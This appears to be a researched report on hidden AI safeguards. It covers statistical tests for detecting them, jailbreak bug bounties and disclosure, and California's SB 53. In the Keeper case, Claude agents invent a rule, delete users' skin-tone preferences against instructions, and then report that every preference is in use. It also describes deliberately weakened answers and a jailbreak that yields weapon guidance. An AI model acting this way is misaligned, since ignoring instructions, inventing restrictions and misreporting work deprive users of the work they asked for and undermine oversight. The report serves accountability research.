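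Leaked instructions have exposed other interventions. In February 2025, users of Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, circulated an instruction for the model to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, confirmed it, blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and said the company had reversed the change. His confirmation mattered because a model can produce a convincing set of instructions that it never received. Even an authentic copy of the standard prompt can leave out safeguards, because it won't include text that the developer adds only to flagged requests, and steering and fine-tuned add-ons don't use prompt text.

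### Comparing outputs

Without a document or a leak, outsiders have to work from the answers. Suppose a model normally succeeds at 80% of some kind of task, and a tester suspects that a hidden safeguard has cut this to 70%. The tester runs the tasks on the suspect system and on one known to be unrestricted, and compares the success rates. The number of runs needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

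The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. With *p*₁ = 0.8 and *p*₂ = 0.7, the squared term is 7.84, the bracketed term is 0.37 and the denominator is 0.01, so *n* is about 290. The tester needs about 580 runs in all, each scored correctly.

A tester can use fewer tasks by giving both systems the same ones and comparing only those where the results differ. If 12.5% of tasks succeed only on the unrestricted system and 2.5% succeed only on the suspect one, about 115 tasks in total are enough to detect the ten-point fall. Testing many subjects separately makes false alarms more likely. With a 5% risk of a false alarm on each of 20 subjects, a tester has a 64% chance of reporting at least one safeguard that doesn't exist.

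The calculation also assumes that the safeguard acts on every test request. If it acts on only some of them, the difference between the groups shrinks, and the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the difference.

| Share of test requests affected | Overall success rate | Runs needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 290 |
| 50% | 75% | 1,090 |
| 10% | 79% | 25,600 |
| 1% | 79.9% | 2.5 million |
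| 0.03% | 79.997% | 2.8 billion |

The last row uses Anthropic's estimate of how much traffic Fable 5's hidden safeguard would affect. Nobody could have found it by sampling ordinary requests. Announcing the rule made the safeguard much easier to detect, because a tester who knew to ask about pretraining pipelines could have started near the top of the table.

Small effects take many tests to confirm, even when the tester knows where to look. Confirming a rise in unfinished coding work from 4% to 13% would take about 150 sessions with each model, and a rise from 4% to 6% would take about 1,860. Reliably establishing the gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench would take nearly 1,400 runs of each model, and Anthropic's score for Mythos 5 is based on 445. If fallbacks came with notices, the company could count them instead.

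Success rates leave out most of the information in an answer. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) use the text itself to check whether a company that sells access to an open model is serving the model it advertises. They send the same prompts to the company's API and to their own copy of the published weights, which is a trustworthy reference, and test whether the two sets of answers could have come from one source.

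Their best test uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. It needs a measure of similarity, *k*, and a simple one worked well: count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. If *a* and *a*′ are answers from the API and *r* and *r*′ come from the reference, the statistic is

MMD² = average *k*(*a*, *a*′) + average *k*(*r*, *r*′) − 2 × average *k*(*a*, *r*)

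Suppose two API answers match at 30 of their first 50 positions on average, as do two reference answers, but an API answer and a reference answer match at only 24. Then MMD² is 30 + 30 − (2 × 24) = 12. If both sets came from the same model, it would be close to zero. To check whether 12 could be due to chance, the tester can pool all the answers, then repeatedly split them into two groups at random and recompute MMD².

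The test detected alterations such as compressing the weights, watermarking the text and fine-tuning the model. With an average of only 10 samples per prompt, its median power was 77.4%, meaning that it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. The researchers then tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 were serving something measurably different from the weights Meta had released. At a 5% false-alarm rate, chance would account for one or two.

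Later work has focused on providers that try to avoid detection, which can serve the model they advertise whenever they recognise a test. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, therefore use ordinary-looking prompts and ask the API for one answer to each. They generate many answers to the same prompt on their own copy of the model, score them all, and note where the API's answer ranks. The ranks should be spread evenly if the models are the same, so bunched ranks indicate that the models differ. The method detected compressed, fine-tuned and substituted models with fewer queries than earlier tests.

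The arithmetic in the table still applies to it, however. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested auditing methods against providers that randomly substitute a cheaper model on some requests, and found that tests based on text alone lose much of their power. Probabilities help a great deal when the API returns them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requests a single token at a time and tracks the average log probabilities. It can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. A developer that wants to keep an intervention hidden can stop returning these numbers.

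Closed models such as Fable 5 have no published weights to use as a reference, so customers can only compare answers across accounts, dates or topics, and any difference may have a cause other than a hidden safeguard. In the first version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had dropped from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The older version nearly always answered "prime" and the newer one nearly always answered "not prime", so the test had detected a change in the model's usual answer, and probably no loss of ability.

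Bugs can look even more like a hidden safeguard. In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic was holding it back to save money. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributed the problems to three separate bugs. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. From outside, this was an unannounced change that affected only some users. Anthropic's own tests had missed the problems users noticed.

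### Asking the model about itself

Asking a chatbot which model it is, or whether it has been told to hold back, gives only weak evidence either way, though many people do this instead of using statistical tests. A model's answer about its name depends on its training and its instructions, and both can be wrong. TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that DeepSeek's V3 model often identified itself as ChatGPT, probably because its training data included text generated by ChatGPT. A fallback model could also give the name of the model it had replaced if the system prompt still contained that name.

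Models are also poor at reporting what influenced them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time. Steering is even harder to report because it adds no text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, steered models towards particular concepts and asked whether they noticed anything. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. A classifier that runs as a separate program may leave the model nothing to detect.

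A model's confession to sabotage is no better evidence than its denial, because a model pressed hard enough may write whatever fits the conversation. Asking a second model doesn't solve this, because it, like the user, sees only the first model's output. According to Infobae, Arbus said that other agents sometimes identify Claude's mistakes or habits as obstruction.

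## What secrecy costs users

Few people will run hundreds of test queries to find out whether a hidden safeguard is weakening their answers, so most people who get a poor answer will have to guess why. Before June 2026, a programmer whose Claude-written code failed would probably have blamed the model or the wording of the request. After Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would weaken some answers without notice, the programmer had another possible explanation and no way to rule it out.

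A programmer who gets a weak answer needs to know the cause to decide what to do next. If the model has made an ordinary mistake, asking again or adding detail will often fix it. If a safeguard has weakened the answer, it will probably weaken the next one too, and the programmer would do better to switch models. According to Fortune (2026), critics of Anthropic's policy expected a tool either to do the job or to tell the user that it wouldn't.

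### How often the safeguard is to blame

Let *s* be the share of a customer's answers that the safeguard weakens, and *e* the share of the other answers that are poor because of ordinary error. If every weakened answer is poor, the probability that a given poor answer came from the safeguard is

*s* / ( *s* + (1 − *s*)*e* )

For a random customer, *s* is 0.03% of traffic, by Anthropic's estimate. For an affected organisation with average traffic, it is about 30%. Anthropic published no figure for *e*, the share of ordinary answers that are poor, so the table uses an assumed value of 20%.

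| Customer | Answers the safeguard weakens | Poor answers that come from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Random customer | 0.03% | 0.15% |
| Affected organisation with ten times the average traffic | 3% | 13% |
| Affected organisation with average traffic | 30% | 68% |

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Some weakened answers would still be good enough, which lowers all three figures. Others would have been poor even without the safeguard, so in the last row the safeguard causes only about 55% of poor answers. The figures are higher for a more reliable model. If only 5% of ordinary answers are poor, the last row rises to 90%, because the model makes fewer ordinary mistakes. Hidden safeguards will therefore cause more suspicion as models improve.

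Customers such as Ready, the travel-app developer, couldn't be sure which row applied to them, and they couldn't have learned much from their own experience with the model. Suppose a million customers each ask five questions, and 1,000 of them are affected at the 30% rate. About 320 unaffected customers will get five poor answers in a row through ordinary error alone, compared with only about 16 affected customers. These customers have the worst experience and are the most likely to complain in public, but about 95% of them would be wrong to blame the safeguard, and the rest would have trouble getting anyone to believe them.

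After a disappointing day with Fable 5, one commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Anthropic's Fable 5 Silent Sabotage Mode* wondered whether he had received a deliberately weakened model. "I'll never know," he wrote. A visible safeguard had blocked his request to convert a text file to a PDF that same day, so he suspected that the hidden one was just as easy to trigger. He planned to cancel his subscription. On the assumptions above, the poor answers he got were probably ordinary mistakes, but Anthropic had given him no way to find out.

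If a developer notifies users every time a safeguard affects an answer, a poor answer without a notice must have another cause. But this only helps users who believe the developer always sends the notice.

### Cost savings and faults look the same

For months before Fable 5, users had been arguing about unexplained poor answers from Claude. In spring 2026 Anthropic changed how much its programming assistant, Claude Code, reasons by default before answering. According to TechDefused, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said the new default was medium effort. More reasoning usually produces better work on hard problems but takes longer and uses more computing power.

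Programmers noticed that something had changed. On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chip company AMD, wrote on the code-sharing site GitHub that she could no longer trust Claude Code with complex engineering. VentureBeat reports that she based this on 6,852 session files. Other users compared outputs, and many suspected that Anthropic was saving money or moving scarce computing power to its Mythos models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Anthropic confirmed that it had adjusted the default but denied doing so because of Mythos or a shortage of computing power.

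Fortune (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson pointed out that the company had listed the change in its changelog, a running list of updates. This announced the change only to people who read changelogs, and the notice didn't appear beside the answers it affected. Cherny noted that users could type a short command to restore high effort. A programmer who knew the cause could therefore fix the problem in seconds, but one who suspected a fault or a hidden restriction had no reason to try the command.

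Users' evidence was hard to interpret. The testing platform BridgeBench reported that Claude's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and people circulated this as proof of a decline. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the two runs used different sets of tasks. Performance on the directly comparable tasks had changed only modestly.

Users also perceive declines when a developer says it has changed nothing. In August 2024, many users thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become less capable, but Anthropic said it had changed neither the model nor the system that served it. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* suggests that people grow used to a model and expect more of it, and that the quality of answers varies by chance. A year later, similar complaints proved partly right when Anthropic found the bugs it described in its postmortem.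 Hidden safeguards are therefore only one source of this suspicion.

The June policy gave users less reason to rely on Anthropic's denials that it had intentionally made its models worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* reports that, during the bug investigation in September 2025, Anthropic said it never deliberately made its models worse, whether because of heavy demand or for any other reason. In April 2026, it again denied intentionally reducing Claude Code's capabilities, according to *Anthropic denies intentional slowdown of Claude Code* (Çıtak, 2026). Less than seven weeks later, it released a model that intentionally gave worse answers to some requests. Both denials may have been true when Anthropic made them, and it had a safety reason for the June change, but users could no longer assume that it would never intentionally make a model's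 answers worse.

### The accusations of November 2026

On 24 November, two weeks after the release of Fable 5.2, the developer Pietro Schirano claimed that Claude models would "try to sabotage the work at every stage" of machine-learning research. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Schirano had built a tool called DoNotSabotage to send such work to OpenAI's Astra or Google's Neon instead. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied the next day that the company didn't degrade answers about AI research when serving them, though it had limited some of Fable 5.2's skills during training.

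More accusations followed over the Thanksgiving holiday. Astropulse, an artist who makes image-generating models, posted pictures from two models he had trained. The one Claude had helped build still produced broken pixel art after 24,000 training steps, while the one built with Neon produced clean images after 4,000. He said Claude had ignored his instructions and built something different from what it described. Arbus answered that the Neon session had started from Claude's work, so the comparison wasn't side by side. Even a side-by-side comparison would have shown only one attempt each by Claude and Neon.

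The most detailed evidence came from Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper. He had asked Neon to check its code for sabotage by Claude. Neon reported that Claude had added rules to ignore members' skin-tone preferences and had deliberately spoiled a model that estimates IQ. Kozloski then published a timeline that his engineer had compiled from Claude's work logs, Slack messages and the code's history. The website Freedom Bunker describes the timeline at length.

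According to this timeline, Keeper's machine-learning lead said on 20 October to keep every preference about looks unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. About an hour later, one of Claude's helper agents (copies of the model that each handle part of a job) called ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside. Another helper soon did the same with skin tone. On 22 October Claude told an engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay. Hours later a review agent recommended leaving the decision to a human, but the agent fixing the code deleted the preferences. In November Claude drafted a message saying that every preference was in use, and another agent carried the exclusion rule into a new task.

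Keeper says that about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. The code discarded a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone, so a member who wanted "light skin and blue eyes" lost the blue eyes too.

Some people doubted the product itself, but the dispute over the logs was about whether Claude had acted silently. A writer known as Crémieux, whom Kozloski had invited to check the logs, said it had not. Claude had told the engineer that its fix would drop the preferences, and a line in the summary attached to the code also mentioned this. Nobody at Keeper caught it. Kozloski replied that the company shipped about a million lines of code a week and that no human read all of them. Like the changelog entry for Claude Code, the notice didn't reach the people who needed it.

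If the timeline is accurate, Claude disregarded an instruction and then misreported what it had done. That is a serious fault in a product that companies pay to write their software, but it is poor evidence of a hidden safeguard. Preferences in a dating app have nothing to do with frontier AI development, and the code lists Opus 5.5, a model without Fable 5.2's training limits, as a co-author. The logs also show that the rule came from a helper's own remark about protected traits. Kozloski was still collecting the logs for the IQ model.

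Other accusers relied on similar audits. A developer known as Wappy had Neon search 40 days of Claude's work for "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense", and Neon labelled 142 of 413 code changes "security theater". Youssof Al Toukhi, who runs a mobile game studio, said Claude had treated a draft consultation paper as law and broken advertising tracking for 60% of the players testing his game. In his audit, he counted 58 such policies in the game's code and attributed about 40 to AI agents.

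An auditor told to look for sabotage tends to find it, and these audits had nothing to compare their counts with. A fairer test would have Neon review code written by several models and by people, without knowing who wrote each piece, and list every change that nobody had requested. If Claude's code had far more unrequested changes, the difference would be worth explaining, but the test still wouldn't show whether a safeguard or a bad habit caused it.

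Arbus blamed Claude's "overcaution", a bad habit of clinging to rules it made up itself. In comments that TechCrunch reported and RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* relayed, he added that this also happened outside machine learning. The Keeper timeline fits his description well, at least in how the rule arose and spread. Overcaution less obviously explains Claude's assurance that every preference was in use, though an agent working from a shortened summary might not have known that another agent had deleted some of them.

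Breunig (2026), a software developer, offers a broader explanation in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*. AI developers train models to make decisions without constantly asking, because users dislike interruptions. Users call the model proactive when they agree with its decisions, but it looks incompetent or hostile when they don't. In his own experiments, Claude would take a passing remark as an instruction and silently change several variables in the next run. He had similar trouble with GPT and GLM models, and even with models whose guardrails had been removed. Written instructions to change one thing at a time largely solved the problem.

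His experience suggests that a model can appear to sabotage research even when no safeguard is involved, but it doesn't show that this happened to Schirano or Astropulse. Breunig also notes that Fable 5.2 scores below the open model GLM-5.3 on a benchmark of AI development, which is roughly what one would expect if the announced training limits work. A researcher who runs into those limits gets no message, although Anthropic does show a notice when Fable 5.2 falls back to Opus 5 on a small set of topics, such as writing low-level programs for unusual AI chips. A researcher who gets poor results would therefore have difficulty telling whether the cause was a training limit, overcaution or an ordinary mistake.

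Breunig had seen no full records of the disputed sessions and no repeatable experiment, so he considered the charge of active sabotage unsubstantiated. That is a fair judgement of the public evidence. Anthropic was better placed to investigate, and Arbus asked Astropulse for the identifiers of his sessions. Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the pro-technology movement e/acc, wanted third parties to run tests instead, saying it was "really hard to trust you guys given you've done this in the past".

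Anthropic disclosed the June safeguard in its own system card, which a company trying to deceive its customers would be unlikely to do, and ended the policy within two days. Yet in late November people were still sharing screenshots of the old card, and Arbus had to explain that it was out of date. Anthropic might reasonably feel punished for its honesty. An undisclosed safeguard would have avoided this trouble for as long as it stayed secret, but if it had leaked, users would have had reason to doubt every disappointing answer they had received since it began.

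### What explanations do for users

Most research on how people react to restrictions with and without an explanation comes from settings other than hidden safeguards. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined 32 million posts on Reddit, a discussion site where moderators don't always explain why they remove a post. Users who received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators, which is encouraging for AI developers, who could not write millions of notices by hand.

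*"Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?"* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after their posts were removed. 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% didn't understand the reason for it. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again.

Neither study assigned explanations at random. Moderators may explain themselves more often in well-run communities or to users who seem willing to learn, so the explanations may not have caused all of the difference. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) reports an experiment with 103 students on an online course who graded one another's work. Students whose grade was lower than they expected trusted the grading system less, unless they were told how it had calculated the grade. Too much detail weakened their trust again. A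 short notice with a reason may therefore help users more than a full account of the classifier.

Experiments with chatbots give hidden safeguards some support. In *"As an AI language model, I cannot"* (2024), Wester, Schrills and colleagues compared several ways of declining a request. Participants found a brief refusal without a reason more frustrating and less useful than the alternatives. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people judged 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Partial answers, which gave general information but left out the details someone could act on, cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The type of response affected people's reactions much more than their reason for asking did.

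This result supports giving partial answers instead of blocking answers entirely, but it doesn't support hiding that they are partial. The participants rated individual responses, so the study didn't measure how people would react if they built software on such responses for a month and then learned that the developer had weakened them. A developer can give a partial answer and say that it is partial. Fable 5's visible fallback does something similar.

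### The burden of visible safeguards

Anthropic defended the hidden safeguard by arguing that a visible one would interrupt many more people. This is a serious objection, because a blocked request definitely disrupts a user's work, while many users would never have heard of the hidden safeguard or thought about it. Fortune (2026) reports that, after the change in June, Anthropic said its restrictions left the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work unaffected. Anthropic's technical documentation nevertheless warns that harmless machine-learning requests can trigger the block on frontier AI development.

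By a rough calculation, the visible safeguard that Mowshowitz imagined, which acts on 0.3% of requests, would produce 3,000 notices per million requests. At the error rate assumed earlier, the same million requests would produce about 200,000 poor answers for reasons unrelated to the safeguard. If dealing with a notice takes as long as checking a suspicious answer, the hidden safeguard wastes more time than the visible one once users check more than 1.5% of those poor answers.

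Most people who use a chatbot for recipes or emails would probably never check any of its answers. Programmers who had read about Fable 5 could easily check more than 1.5% of theirs, and each check would take longer than reading a notice, since they would have to repeat the task with another model. The hidden safeguard might therefore have saved the general public time while taking more from the customers who depended most on the model.

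The calculation leaves out honest researchers whose requests the classifier flags by mistake. A visible safeguard may interrupt them several times a day. A hidden one would have flagged fewer of them, but each person it flagged could have spent days following bad advice, with no reason to complain to Anthropic about a classifier error.

When a visible safeguard blocks harmless requests, the developer can also use those complaints to correct the classifier. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer unnecessary blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Customers can compare that figure with the number of notices they receive, but they had no similar way to check Anthropic's expectation that the hidden safeguard would produce very few false positives.

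## How outsiders can check safeguards whose details are withheld

People use professional testers' scores to choose a model or judge how dangerous it is, and a hidden safeguard can distort a score without the tester noticing. Testers therefore need to know more about a safeguard than how many notices it sends. Publishing everything would solve this problem but also help attackers, so developers, testers and legislators have come up with several arrangements in which only some people see the details.

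### Benchmarks and experiments

Suppose a safeguard acts on a share *q* of the tasks in a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. If the system scores *a* on the tasks the safeguard leaves alone and *b* on the rest, its overall score is

(1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*

A tester can use the notices from a visible safeguard to score the affected and unaffected tasks separately, but if the safeguard is hidden, the tester sees only the overall score. A score of 70% may come from a system that gets 70% in every subject, or from one that gets 30% in a weakened subject that makes up a fifth of the test and 80% in the rest. Someone who buys the second system for work in the weakened subject will get much worse results than the overall score led them to expect.

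Fable 5's visible safeguards show how much safeguards can change a benchmark score. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI scored the model in two ways. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, the pair got 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Vals counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 had therefore correctly answered about 38 of every 100 questions. The same change lowered Vals' overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a tester who looked just at the index would have missed the large drop on GPQA Diamond.

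Testers may have to work to account for even a visible safeguard. In Claude Code, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done what. From such logs, Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and that the pass rate was 17.6% where Opus 4.8 took over. The classifier flagged science questions, which may be harder or easier than the others, so 22.8% doesn't show how Fable 5 would have scored on the whole test. To measure that score, testers would have needed access to Fable 5 without its classifiers.

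Hidden safeguards can do more damage in research, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. For example, a scientist might compare two training methods using code written by a model. If a safeguard weakens the model's help with only one of the methods, the better method may get the worse result. Repeating the experiment with the same model won't expose the error, because the safeguard will probably act again.

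Fable 5's original safeguard would have most distorted studies of how well AI can do AI research, because it weakened the model's performance on that work. Outsiders would have underestimated how much the model could speed up AI development, the risk Anthropic cited as its reason for the safeguard. For a better estimate, they would have had to rely on Anthropic's own tests.

Outsiders also could not tell whether a restriction was meant to prevent harm or to hold back competitors. Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power* quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which claimed soon after the launch that Fable 5 was already filtering the firm's work on running AI models efficiently on graphics chips. The safeguard on AI development gave users no notice, so the firm had either triggered one of the visible classifiers or guessed why its answers were poor.

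A rival and an ordinary customer could check whether a visible safeguard treats them equally by sending the same requests and comparing how often the classifier flags each of them. If the safeguard were hidden, they would need hundreds of scored answers to see a difference. Equal treatment wouldn't rule out an intent to target rivals, because a developer can write a rule that applies to everyone but mostly affects its rivals. To judge the motive, somebody has to read the company's internal reasons for the rule.

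Testers also have information they need to keep secret. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the private questions for 30 days. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes using cryptography and secure hardware to keep the questions secret from the developer and the model secret from the tester. This would protect the puzzles, but the developer would still have to prove that the tested model had the same safeguards as the one its customers use.

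### Scores with and without safeguards

FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues for publishing two sets of results. "Pre-mitigation" tests measure what a model can do before the developer adds safeguards, which indicates what an attacker could gain if the safeguards failed or someone stole the weights. "Post-mitigation" tests measure how often the finished system still gives dangerous help, including when people attack it.

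The researchers illustrated this with four models that have long since been replaced. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured the models' chemistry knowledge with questions relevant to weapons but harmless enough not to trigger a filter. They then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
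|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Judged only by compliance, o1 looks about as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it knew much more chemistry, so a successful jailbreak would probably have been more useful to an attacker. The researchers also sorted the models into safer and riskier groups using cut-offs they admit were arbitrary, but the comparison between o1 and Gemini doesn't depend on those cut-offs.

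This method fails when safeguards are hidden. The researchers could treat a wrong answer to a harmless question as ignorance because they assumed that no filter had interfered. If a developer secretly weakens answers about chemistry, the model will seem to know less than it does, and outsiders will underestimate what a jailbreak could release. Only the developer, or someone it trusts with the unprotected model, can then measure what the model knows.

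Developers have been inconsistent about reporting test results for both the finished product and versions that rarely refuse. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic reported results only for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused, while Google reported them only for the finished Gemini 1.5 models. Anthropic came closer to the recommended practice when it published Terminal-Bench scores for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, though Terminal-Bench measures general coding rather than help with dangerous tasks.

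Publishing a high pre-mitigation score probably does little to help attackers choose which model to target, since developers advertise their models' abilities anyway. A developer that is still worried about this can choose a milder option from the same paper and disclose only whether the model passed a danger threshold set in advance. Post-mitigation scores go out of date. Anthropic can retune a classifier at any time, so a score means little unless the tester also records the date and the version of the safeguards.

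### Reviewing safeguards in confidence

A developer that won't publish a safeguard's details can still show them to some outsiders. The main arrangements differ in who sees the details and who is free to criticize them.

| Arrangement | Who sees the details | Who can object | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted report with a full version on request | Approved officials, developers and researchers | Readers of the full version | Whatever the public would need to repeat the tests |
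| Bug bounty under a confidentiality agreement | The developer, and each participant for his or her own findings | Participants, but only to the developer | The developer's grading |
| Coordinated disclosure of jailbreaks | The finder and the affected developers, then the public in outline | Anyone, once the developer has had time to fix the flaw | Harmless requests blocked by mistake |
| Government testing | Officials | The government | Commercial motives |
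| Evaluators embedded in the company | The evaluators | Depends on their terms | Depends on their terms |

Timm and colleagues left operational details out of the public report on FAR.AI's July 2026 jailbreak tests. They sent a full version to the companies before publication so that the companies could correct factual errors and improve their safeguards. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, other frontier developers and established security researchers can ask for the full version by stating who they are and what they want it for.

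Sharing the full report only with selected readers works well for jailbreaks, because ordinary readers don't need the exact wording of an attack. But they have to trust FAR.AI's choice of who sees it, and an unknown researcher without an institution may find it hard to get access. FAR.AI also tests unreleased models for many developers, which is a reason to want a second opinion from someone without such ties, and the full report makes one possible.

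In a bug bounty, the developer controls what outsiders may say. Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain that researchers must be accepted, sign a confidentiality agreement and submit their findings for grading under rules they can't see. They need permission to share their findings with anyone else, and Anthropic's terms extend this requirement to jailbreaks it has already fixed.

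Temporary silence makes sense because a jailbreak published too early could help someone build a weapon. That risk doesn't justify keeping a flaw's existence secret after the developer has fixed it. The agreements also leave unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. They make published bounty results hard to interpret, too. If a developer announces that nobody found a serious jailbreak, a participant who thinks the grading was wrong can't publish the evidence.

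Researchers outside a bounty have fewer ways to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any ordinary programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it directs users to feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a jailbreak method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included censored evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply.

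They propose that developers keep reporting channels open all year, publish their grading rules, and let researchers describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place. Later, an independent clearinghouse would grade reports, alert every affected company and government body at once, and publish how long each company took to fix its model. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. As head of FAR.AI, Gleave would gain from better rules for such testing, but CERT's record supports the proposal. Anthropic's newer channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 already lets researchers report the same flaw to other developers and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

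All these rules deal with harmful uses that safeguards fail to catch. A clearinghouse for jailbreaks would have no reason to take a complaint from a biologist whose harmless question set off a classifier, and if the safeguard is hidden, she won't know she has a complaint to make.

Government testers can go further than bounty participants, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it attacked the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends also giving such institutes the model without its safeguards, under strict security, so that they can check the developer's claims. Governments can also act on their objections. In June, a government letter led to Fable 5's suspension, but it gave no details of the security concern, so customers who lost access couldn't judge whether the decision was sound. Confidential review can require the public to trust a secretive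 agency as well as a secretive developer. A security agency also has little reason to check how many honest users a safeguard obstructs or whether it protects the developer's market share.

An evaluator working inside the company could ask those questions. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. An embedded evaluator could have read the internal discussion of Fable 5's hidden safeguard before the launch and asked why it was the only safeguard that gave no notice. The value of the promise will depend on whether evaluators can see commercial documents as well as safety tests, and whether they can publish criticism without the company's permission. If they need permission, they will know more than bounty participants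 but will still be no freer to publish it.

### What California and New York require

These arrangements are voluntary for the developer. The forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* suggested that the hostile reaction to Fable 5 might lead developers to keep the next hidden safeguard entirely secret. Whether that would be legal depends on the safeguard's purpose.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a report when they release a new model. The report, which can be a system card, must include the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, say how far outside evaluators took part, and publish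 a separate framework describing how they reduce such risks.

A developer could read "restrictions on uses" to mean only limits on what customers may do, which a usage policy already covers. The phrase could also include limits on what the model will do for customers. Anthropic would probably have met this requirement on either reading, because it described Fable 5's hidden safeguard in the system card. Neither reading requires a developer to tell a user when a safeguard is triggered.

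SB 53's rules on risk cover only catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A filter for questions about biological weapons clearly concerns such a risk, but a hidden measure that only stops rivals from copying the model doesn't. The law therefore requires the least openness about safeguards of the second kind, where outsiders have most reason to question the developer's motives.

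SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could be breaking this rule if it claimed to notify users whenever its biology safeguards intervened but secretly weakened some answers. A developer that never mentioned the secret measure would be harder to catch.

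The law lets developers redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, unless the description would itself reveal what the redaction is meant to protect, and they must keep the full version for five years. This is better than an unexplained redaction, because readers can challenge the stated reason and the evidence will still exist if a dispute reaches court. But the law doesn't appoint anyone to read the full version and check that the redactions were necessary.

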